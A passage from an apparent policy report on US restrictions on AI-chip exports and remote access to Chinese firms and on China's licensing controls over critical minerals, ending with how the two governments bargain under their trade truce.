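The relaxation applied only to chips going from the United States to users in China or Macau. If the same Chinese company wanted them for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS still applied a presumption of denial. Beijing took the opposite position. According to AI Central, it told companies to buy from Nvidia only for their overseas operations, and in January Chinese customs officers received instructions to block the H200.

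According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for the Chinese market by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing's approval. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said later that month that production would restart. But in April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) still found shipments into China highly uncertain.

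### The rule of November 2026

All these controls applied to the movement of chips, so a Chinese company could avoid them by renting chips that stayed outside China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that such rentals were legal even in data centres inside the United States. It expected Chinese customers to rent much of the capacity that large cloud companies were building in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, under contracts of five to seven years.

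The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this *remote access*. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes it in detail. The rule covers data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into such a data centre. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

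The threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The most powerful version of the H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to specifications listed by Spheron, a cloud company. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high, which depends on skipping zeros in the calculation, but BIS does not count it. The slower plug-in version has a TPP of 12,104, so 992 of those would exceed the threshold. The H200 has the same TPP as the faster H100. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 are enough.

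This threshold is very low by the standards of large AI developers. IFP estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, so the threshold is less than 0.1 per cent of current use. Data centres with a few small Chinese customers do not have to apply for licences, but a company that trains leading models will exceed the threshold.

Several provisions make it harder to stay below the threshold on paper:

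- **Linked data centres.** BIS adds up the computing power of facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- **Changes of use.** An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a licence before it gives Chinese companies more than the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **No de minimis exemption.** American chips remain subject to the rule after a manufacturer builds them into a foreign-made server, however small their share of its value.

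Separate sites could still each provide a little less than 12,000,000 TPP. This would help little with training a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly and the sites would probably count as linked. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among independent sites, so the rule may restrict it less. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt if they meet certain conditions.

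Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". A data centre that keeps its Chinese customers could lose access to every later generation of American chips, so it has to weigh a few years of rent against its future as a business. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

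A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. The stated reason is a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will divert the chips. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, so Amazon or Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor has to apply for one. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that governments that tolerate evasion could face penalties, including import restrictions.

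The rule also narrows the ways foundries and packaging companies can rebut the presumption that a chip belongs in 3A090.a. It formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the control-list category for model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.

The National Security Council and the Treasury, rather than BIS, ordered and wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen this happen before, according to Stan. Commerce issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) links the unusual procedure to a dispute inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed Commerce to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for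 supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Commerce reportedly paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and it did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November.

### Licensing as a source of information

A licensing system also produces records, so a chokepoint can have a panopticon effect as well. To sell H200s to China, an exporter must state how many it has shipped in the United States, list the remote users from China and seven other places, and describe how the buyer will guard the chips and screen customers. The November rule adds monthly reports on shipments to American companies in the five newly restricted countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

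The U.S. government had lacked much of this information. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's computing power only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because little was known about rented and smuggled chips, and recommended that the government create ways to monitor them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August 2026, BIS was mapping how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese company Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model, and a White House official had accused the company of training it on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Three months later, the administration restricted such rentals.

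The records cover only those who apply or report honestly, which excludes smugglers. A total ban would leave fewer legal transactions to observe, so a government that wants to know what Chinese developers are doing has some reason to let them keep renting AI chips under supervision.

### Rented and smuggled chips

IFP estimated in October 2026 that almost half of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies came from chips they rented abroad (24 per cent) or chips smuggled into China (22 per cent), according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존*. Before the new rule, IFP expected their total computing power to rise from the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, and the rented part from 1 million to 2.8 million. American-designed chips of all kinds would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции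 США через облака* (2026) reports.

The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports IFP's forecast that the share of smuggled chips will be only 7 per cent at the end of 2027. Taken literally, the two shares imply that the stock of smuggled chips would shrink from about 1 million H100 equivalents to 0.6 million. Chips seldom leave service that fast, so the two shares may measure different things.

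Other estimates of smuggling vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents for the whole period to the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all Chinese computing power at the time. The lower end of that range is the best supported, because indictments and investigative reports alone account for nearly 300,000.

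Trade statistics offer limited evidence of chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. But countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

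*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, company data and Southeast Asian trade data to identify several ways in which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Chinese universities acquire some, and others pass through Southeast Asian countries. Kondi also traced the ownership of one importer that had bought $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny. These methods all exploit the fact that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can license the first sale but has few people to check where a server is a year later. BIS had eight export control officers abroad in 2025 and planned to have 20 by the end of 2026. If Congress approves the money, there will be 65 by the end of 2027.

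The November rule had effects within days, even though the deadline for existing data centres was months away. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 정 cites. DAMAC, a company from the United Arab Emirates that reportedly supplied Nvidia computing power to Alibaba, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas chips completely, a loss it could not make up with Chinese chips.

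Moonshot's expectation is the most direct evidence that access to rented chips matters, but it comes from unnamed sources and concerns a complete cutoff. Data-centre professionals quoted in Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* say that many Chinese companies train models abroad and run them at home. For these companies, the rule threatens the development of new models more than existing services. Computing power is also only one influence on progress. IFP estimates that the United States has a roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind.

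### Whether to sell China more chips

Supporters of sales, most prominently Huang, argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, while exports keep its developers dependent on American technology. A Chinese developer that has written its software for Nvidia chips finds it hard to switch, so Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply. In the terms of the previous section, supporters want to stop China from improving its *outside option*. Sales also bring in revenue that Nvidia can spend on research.

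IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* disputes the assumption that American chips would displace Chinese ones. It argues that Chinese manufacturers cannot meet domestic demand, so every imported chip adds to China's total, and that Beijing would protect its own chipmakers through procurement rules whatever Washington did. Chinese customs blocked the H200 when Washington allowed it. This supports the claim about protection but weakens the claim that imports add to China's total, because a chip that China refuses adds nothing to its computing power.

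IFP estimates that, without exports or smuggling, chips produced in 2026 would give the United States 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China. It calculates that unrestricted H200 exports would reduce this advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Nvidia would also need scarce memory and packaging capacity to fill the Chinese orders, which could delay newer chips for American customers. The January rule addresses both concerns with its 50 per cent limit and its conditions on supply, although an exporter's certificate cannot easily prove what a foundry would have made instead.

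Sceptics of selling AI chips to China also point to how little China can produce itself. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even on those assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. Some advocates of tight limits add that AI may soon speed up its own development, in which case a temporary lead in computing could have lasting consequences.

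Rhodium Group estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies could use under two policies. In the first, Washington lets Chinese customers rent chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
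|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement gives the United States a larger lead whether Chinese production grows quickly or slowly. But if the controls themselves caused the faster growth, the lead in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy, and Washington would have given up the revenue for a temporary advantage. The disagreement is therefore about how much American policy affects the growth of Chinese chipmaking. If Beijing pursues self-reliance at full speed regardless, as IFP believes, the case for strict limits is strong. Both policies also depend on stopping smuggling and unsupervised rentals, because Chinese companies have little reason to accept supervision if they can avoid it.

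Other countries' dependence on American hardware does not guarantee that they will want American models. The Trump administration wants the world to use American AI, and chips and cloud services are the most successful part of that effort. But Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that data centres full of American chips also run Chinese models for foreign customers.

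The frequent reversals weaken both strategies. A Chinese company will hesitate to build its business on chips that Washington banned in April and allowed in July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes mixed signals in January 2026, when the administration opened the way for H200 sales just as Congress moved to restrict remote access.

A law would be harder to reverse than a regulation. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and in August the bill was awaiting action in the Senate. It would treat remote access to a chip as equivalent to exporting it. The November rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover chips that have never left the United States. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were also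 considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill in early December.

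## How China controls access to critical minerals

China controls critical minerals much as the United States controls AI chips. Companies need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to export listed goods, which are mostly refined metals, compounds and magnets rather than ore.

### Why refining is the chokepoint

A country can mine its own ore and still depend on China to process it. In 2019, the Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California sent 98 per cent of its output to China because it lacked processing capacity. Its owner, MP Materials, stopped those shipments in April 2025 but could still refine only about half of what it mined, according to *Chained to China*, a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

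Rare earths occur together and are chemically alike, so separating them is the hardest part of processing. Germanium, which comes mainly from zinc refining, is a by-product like gallium, so the supply of both depends on which refineries and smelters recover them. The necessary equipment is also scarce. The IEA finds that refiners of ultra-pure gallium rely on one or two specialised equipment suppliers. Only one supplier outside China sells the equipment for an important process that improves rare-earth magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Since December 2023, China has also restricted exports of its technology for processing rare earths and extracting gallium.

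China's share of sintered magnets, the main high-performance type, rose from about half in 2005 to 94 per cent in 2024, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. These magnets often contain small amounts of dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths. *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, a USGS data sheet (Johnston, 2026), shows where American imports come from but does not give China's share of world refining for these elements.

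| Material | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Primary gallium | 99% of production (2025) | Schnebele |
| Germanium | Largest producer; estimates of world output are hard to verify | Tolcin |
| Natural graphite | About 80% of output | The Straits Times |
| Battery-grade graphite | 96% of processing (2024) | USCC |
| Magnet rare earths | 60% of mining, 91% of refining (2024) | IEA |
| Terbium, holmium and lutetium | 100% of U.S. imports (2021–24) | Johnston |
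| Sintered rare-earth magnets | 94% of production (2024) | IEA |

### From informal embargo to export law

China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010 after Japanese and Chinese vessels collided near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Beijing published no legal basis for the cutoff and never called it a ban. Smugglers continued to move rare earths out of China, and the World Trade Organization later ruled against China's export quotas. Beijing then tightened its control of the industry, reducing the number of rare-earth producers from over 100 to six by 2016. Further mergers created China Rare Earth Group in 2021.

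The Export Control Law of 2020 brought China's list of dual-use goods, its licensing requirements and its checks on foreign buyers into one system. Article 49 of regulations issued in 2024 also allows the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) to require a licence when a company outside China sells certain foreign-made goods that contain Chinese materials or depend on Chinese technology.

MOFCOM can aim these powers at goods, companies or whole countries. Licensing rules for a mineral apply to every buyer. MOFCOM also keeps an export control list of foreign organisations that may not receive Chinese dual-use goods, and a watchlist of others that need closer scrutiny. In February 2026, it put 20 Japanese organisations on each. China can also use its unreliable entity list to exclude foreign companies from trade and investment in China. It added 14 names to that list in October 2025.

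China's Ministry of Commerce defends its export controls on rare earths as "an internationally common practice" in answers to questions reported in SMM's *Ministry of Commerce*. The USCC agrees that the Chinese system resembles the American one in many ways, but objects that China does not base its controls on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate their lists of dual-use goods. The USCC also objects that Beijing keeps its decisions opaque so that it can adjust or deny them.

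### What each control answered

MOFCOM usually cites national security and non-proliferation to justify its controls, but most of them followed a U.S. measure. The USCC mostly inferred the causes in this table from that timing. The last column gives each control's status in early December 2026.

| Effective | Chinese measure | Probable cause | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | U.S. chip controls of October 2022 | In force |
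| December 2023 | Licences for graphite | U.S. chip controls of October 2023 | In force |
| September 2024 | Licences for antimony | U.S. talks with allies on chipmaking equipment | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to the U.S. military | U.S. chip controls of December 2024 | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States; stricter checks on graphite | The same controls | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
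| February 2025 | Licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, indium and molybdenum | U.S. tariffs | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths and related magnets | U.S. tariffs | In force |
| Mostly due in November and December 2025 (announced in October) | Licences for five more rare earths, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | U.S. rule on companies owned by Entity List firms | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

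Some controls are not obviously a response to U.S. action. In July 2025, China restricted exports of battery technology and of technology for processing gallium and lithium. The USCC suggests that Beijing may have wanted leverage in trade talks, or to keep a technical advantage at home.

Unlike the earlier measures, the December 2024 ban singled out the United States and prohibited other countries from passing the materials on to it. MOFCOM warned South Korean makers of transformers, batteries and electric vehicles that violations could lead to penalties. Licensing had already allowed China to stop sales without announcing a ban. According to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China's mineral export restrictions* (2025), some countries, notably the United States and the Netherlands, faced complete bans in practice before any official ones.

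China suspended the ban and the October 2025 controls that November, under a truce with Washington. The April 2025 rules stayed in force, though Johnston notes that by December MOFCOM had begun granting general licences to selected exporters. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) report the latest extensions, both of about two months. The second extension covers only one clause of the 2024 announcement, and the clause that bans dual-use exports to American military users still applies (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

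### The October 2025 rules and their American counterparts

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) was China's first detailed attempt to regulate goods made abroad. It covers magnets, sputtering targets (pieces of metal that chip fabs use to deposit thin films), and parts that contain either. Its main provisions have close American counterparts.

| Question | Chinese rule | American rule |
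|---|---|---|
| How much domestic content brings in a foreign product? | Listed Chinese rare earths worth 0.1% of its value | Usually more than 25% controlled American content; no minimum for AI chips under the November 2026 rule |
| Does domestic technology count? | Yes, for mining, separation, metal-making, magnet-making and recycling | Yes, under the foreign direct product rule |
| Do domestic goods stay controlled abroad? | Yes | Yes |
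| Does a listing cover subsidiaries? | Yes, if the listed company owns at least 50% | Yes, at the same level, under a rule of September 2025 |
| How does the ministry treat military uses? | Refusal in principle | Licence rules that depend on the item, user and destination |
| How does it treat advanced chips and AI? | Case-by-case review | Presumption of denial or case-by-case review for China, depending on the chip |

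China's threshold is 0.1 per cent, while the usual American one is 25 per cent. If a German company made a motor worth €200, 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium would be enough to require a Chinese licence, whereas the equivalent American threshold would be €50. China's rule covers exports to anywhere outside mainland China, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, so the motor would need a licence whether the buyer was in France or the United States.

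The provision on technology applies whether or not the rare earths come from China, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. A refinery in Malaysia that used controlled Chinese technology to separate rare earths from Australian ore could therefore need a Chinese licence to export them. The provision works like the American rule that lets Washington control exports of a Taiwanese chip because of the machines used to make it.

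MOFCOM would give chips and AI special treatment by reviewing each application that involved logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, the equipment and materials for making them, or AI research with potential military uses. The ministry could have used these reviews to slow deliveries to the companies that Washington relies on to keep its lead in chips.

The USCC cautions against equating the two systems, because Chinese officials have little experience enforcing rules abroad. China suspended the provisions on content and technology before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so no foreign company has had to apply under them. Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) traces the notice to Article 49 of the 2024 regulations, which the truce did not repeal, so MOFCOM could bring back similar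 rules without new legislation.

### What a licence application reveals

Suppose a German manufacturer orders magnets containing dysprosium from a Chinese factory. *Announcement No.18 of 2025* (2025), issued that April by China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), requires the factory to apply for an export licence. MOFCOM can ask who will use the magnets and for what purpose, so the German customer must tell the factory that it builds motors, and perhaps also who buys them.

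If MOFCOM approves the application, the factory declares the shipment to customs and gives the control number for this type of magnet, 1C905.a. Customs officers can question the declaration and hold the goods until they are satisfied, so the magnets can arrive late even after MOFCOM's approval.

The suspended October rules would have extended the inquiry beyond Germany. The Chinese factory would have had to ship the magnets with a declaration of compliance, and the German company would have had to ship each motor with one stating what percentage of the motor's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. To sell the motors to an American drone maker, the German company would have needed its own licence from MOFCOM, and the Chinese version of its documents would have been definitive. MOFCOM would in principle have refused a licence if the drones were for a foreign military, so a buyer could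 have concealed a military contract only by lying to the ministry that controlled its supply.

This process gives China a panopticon effect. The USCC warns that MOFCOM can use license applications to map foreign supply chains and find new points of leverage. Information about a company's normal purchases could also reveal when it is stockpiling. Beijing has told foreign companies not to stockpile rare earths or magnets if they want to keep their supply.

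Foreign companies may find it harder to investigate their Chinese suppliers in return. China's April 2026 regulations prohibit collecting supply-chain information inside the country in ways that violate Chinese law. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* explains that the prohibition refers to existing laws on national security, data and espionage, but that its scope remains undefined. A company auditing a Chinese factory may therefore not know in advance which questions it can legally ask.

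### Effects on prices and production

The first metals China placed under export controls became especially scarce. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs reports that exports of unwrought gallium were near zero throughout 2025, and that European prices were up 365 per cent. Antimony prices were up 437 per cent. According to Tolcin, China exported 7,520 kilograms of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2025, down from 36,656 in the same period of 2023. The European price of germanium averaged $1,392 a kilogram in 2023 and reached $5,380 in October 2025.

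U.S. imports of germanium metal and germanium dioxide together fell by only a quarter in 2025, measured by germanium content. Imports of the metal fell by two-thirds, from 21,000 to 7,000 kilograms, but imports of the dioxide rose from 11,000 to 17,000. Tolcin suspects that companies bought the extra dioxide ahead of possible tariffs on Canadian goods, so it may not be a lasting replacement for the metal.

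The controls also made the same metals much cheaper inside China than outside it. In 2026, the IEA found that gallium, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. So even a foreign manufacturer that gets a licence may pay far more than a Chinese competitor.

For carmakers, the immediate problem was availability. Between April and June 2025, MOFCOM approved an estimated 25 per cent of rare-earth licence applications. Shortages temporarily closed a Ford plant in Chicago and stopped factories in Europe and Japan. The IEA calculates that a tripling of rare-earth prices would add only 0.1 per cent to the cost of a car, so manufacturers could have paid much more if supplies had been available. Exports recovered in the following months as MOFCOM granted more licences.

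That recovery was mostly in magnets. Silverado's *China's Global Exports of Rare Earth Elements and Rare Earth Permanent Magnets* (2026) found that China exported more magnets in January and February 2026 than in the same months of either of the previous two years, although sales to the United States were 22 per cent below their 2025 level. Controlled metals and compounds remained scarce. China sent 56 tonnes of them to the United States between May 2025 and February 2026, 93 per cent less than the 792 tonnes it sent over the same months a year earlier. China thus kept car factories supplied while withholding the materials that foreign companies would need to make their own magnets.

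Johnston's data show U.S. imports of heavy rare earths rising from 74 to 100 tonnes in 2025, which seems to contradict this. But the data cover all suppliers and the whole year, including the months before the controls, and exclude yttrium, samarium, gadolinium and scandium. Most of the trade that Silverado measured must have been in those four elements.

Yttrium shortages have caused some of the clearest industrial harm since the truce. Silverado cites a February 2026 Reuters report that they had forced some aerospace suppliers to pause production. The same report described worsening shortages in the chip industry, but the evidence that chipmakers lost output is weaker. U.S. imports of gallium arsenide wafers, which are used in specialised chips and lasers, fell by about a quarter in 2025. They had already fallen much more in 2023, and Schnebele does not attribute the latest drop to China's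 ban.

Defence suppliers delayed production after the April 2025 controls because many held less than a year's stock of critical minerals, and some had only enough for a few months. The USCC cites an industry estimate that 78 per cent of the components in American weapons systems contain critical minerals from China. A Virginia-class submarine uses 4,200 kilograms of rare earths.

The IEA estimates that the October 2025 rules, if fully implemented, could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. China has never attempted full implementation. The shortages of 2025 are better evidence of a licensing system's practical effects, and they hit particular factories far harder than whole economies.

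### New targets and new regulations in 2026

China kept adding American companies to its lists during the truce. On 22 June 2026, it put MP Materials, USA Rare Earth and eight other American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement. *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) describes this as retaliation for the Pentagon's decision to label leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. MOFCOM was unusually open about the connection, saying it was responding to "malicious actions" by the U.S. government.

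Exporters may not supply dual-use goods to the ten companies, and no one in any country may transfer dual-use goods of Chinese origin to them. MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are trying to develop alternatives to Chinese supply, but much of the equipment for processing rare earths comes from China. If the ban covers equipment they need, it could delay the projects that would weaken China's leverage.

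China had also broadened its legal powers that April through State Council Decree 834. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) explains that the decree combines export controls and measures against foreign sanctions in one framework, and that it can apply to companies' commercial decisions as well as to acts of foreign governments. A foreign company that disrupts supplies to Chinese companies could face trade restrictions, investment bans or visa suspensions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026).

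Six days after publishing that decree, the State Council issued Decree 835, which targets foreign laws that Beijing considers improperly extraterritorial. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds few entirely new legal concepts in the two decrees, which mostly organise and expand tools that China had developed since 2020. They matter in practice because they can force companies to choose between following American rules and following Chinese ones. If a foreign chipmaker stops supplying Huawei because American rules require it, Chinese officials could treat its compliance as harm to a Chinese supply chain.

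### Limits on China's leverage

Small volumes make some minerals easy to withhold but also easy to hide or store. American users consumed 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, which would fit on one heavy lorry. Chinese customs agencies have long lacked the staff and resources to police exports thoroughly, and the USCC expects enforcement to be weakest in industries with many private producers. Rare earths are easier to control because a few state-owned companies dominate the industry. But once a metal has left China, MOFCOM relies on foreign companies to obey its ban on re-exports, and American gallium imports grew even in the year of the ban.

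Stockpiles would reduce the harm from a sudden cutoff at fairly low cost. The IEA estimates that reserves of eleven high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) lists 300 tons of neodymium-praseodymium oxide and 450 tons of magnet material among the U.S. government's possible purchases for 2025. Building reserves during a shortage would not help much, though, because a government would have to compete with its own manufacturers for the little that China was releasing.

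China also risks its reputation as a supplier. After its exports recovered in 2025, magnets made elsewhere still sold at a significant premium, which the IEA attributes to buyers giving more weight to security. Beijing has so far limited its own losses by restricting goods that earn it little but that foreign factories badly need. Restricting medicines or common electronics would cost Chinese exporters more and provoke more resentment.

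Japan has tried longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After the 2010 embargo, it financed foreign mines, built reserves and helped manufacturers use less. Its total demand fell by 30 per cent, and China's share of its supply fell from more than 90 to about 60 per cent. That did not protect Japan when Beijing restricted dual-use exports to it in January 2026. Silverado found that Japan's imports of controlled rare-earth metals and compounds from China averaged more than 100 tonnes a month in the second half of 2025, fell to zero in January and recovered to only 7.1 tonnes in February.

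## How the two governments bargain when each can cut the other off

When only one country holds a chokepoint, its target must either comply or lose access. When both hold one, the country making the threat must also count what the reply would cost it. Suppose Washington is considering a new restriction on chips. It gains by going ahead only if

G > C + p × R

Here G is what Washington gains by slowing China down, C is what its own companies lose in sales, R is the damage if Beijing withholds minerals in return, and p is the probability that Beijing does so. If G is 10, C is 2 and R is 12, Washington should hold back whenever it thinks retaliation is more than two-thirds likely. Beijing faces the same calculation with the roles reversed.

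A chokepoint is usually most valuable to its owner before the owner uses it. A buyer that has already lost its supply has little more to fear, so the owner can bargain only by offering to restore access. The buyer will also start paying for substitutes that once looked too expensive.

The calculation also changes as each side develops substitutes. If new American refineries and magnet plants reduced R from 12 to 6, Washington would gain from the restriction even if retaliation were certain, because C and R would add up to only 8. Beijing therefore has reason to worry that the United States will build refineries during a long truce, and Washington has reason to worry that Chinese chipmakers will improve. Each is tempted to press its demands while its leverage lasts, but actually cutting off supplies would make the other side build substitutes faster.

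Suspending a control until a fixed date is a compromise. Companies can trade, but the rule stays on the books, and the other government has to keep earning extensions. The government that suspended the control can restore it by letting the date pass, whereas if it had abolished the control, it would have to announce a new one and take the blame.

### From tariff war to truce

The tariff war of 2025 led to "triple-digit levies", according to *US says China trade truce extended as Trump welcomes Xi* (2026). In April, China responded with licensing rules for seven rare earths and a ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Carmakers soon ran short of magnets. Washington announced a framework deal with Beijing in June and lifted restrictions on chip-design software exports in July. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese controls helped make Washington back down.

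The calm lasted until 30 September, when BIS extended the Entity List to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Beijing announced its much wider mineral controls nine days later, and Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and agreed on a one-year truce. BIS suspended the subsidiary rule, and China suspended the October controls and its ban on gallium and related exports to the United States. Washington also cut its fentanyl-related tariffs by ten percentage points, according to the Taiwanese site yam News, and Beijing promised to buy large amounts of soybeans and other farm goods.

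These terms mostly returned the two countries to where they stood in September 2025, when the tariff war was already under way. The American rule was about six weeks old, and most of the Chinese controls had not yet taken effect. Washington kept its older chip controls and Beijing kept its April licensing rules, both of which did more damage. Japan's trade promotion agency considered the April rules the most disruptive of China's measures, based on the enquiries it received from companies in 2025, according to the Japanese trade site Asiatopro. The site adds that people often confuse the two sets of Chinese rules and believe the April ones are suspended.

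### The summits and the expiry dates

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their Beijing summit in May led to a Board of Trade, through which officials discuss tariffs and purchases, and to a Chinese pledge to buy Boeing aircraft. The summit settled nothing about technology restrictions.

On 23 September, the day before the Washington summit, Bessent announced its main result, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), Bessent had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" with Vice Premier He Lifeng but did not promise to finish one by that date. The two sides also agreed to discuss reciprocal tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and to set up a working group on agriculture. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) also reports a deal for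 China to import American coal in 2027 and 2028. A separate agreement set up talks on AI.

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November produced less. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the Board of Trade had first met only six days earlier, by video. China's account of the summit did not mention the truce, rare earths or chip controls.

The two governments put most of the extension into law on 9 November. China did not extend its suspension of the gallium ban until 24 November, after the Shenzhen summit, and the expiry dates are not all the same:

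| Suspended measure | Suspended by | Suspension ends |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 controls on rare earths, battery technology and some foreign-made goods | China | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | China | 27 January 2027 |
| Additional 24 per cent tariff on American goods | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | China | Two months from 10 November 2026 |
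| Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | United States | 10 January 2027 |

The American date comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's Customs Tariff Commission set the tariff terms and kept a further 10 per cent tariff in place. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists other suspensions that the two governments extended, including those of Chinese port fees and American measures against China's maritime industry.

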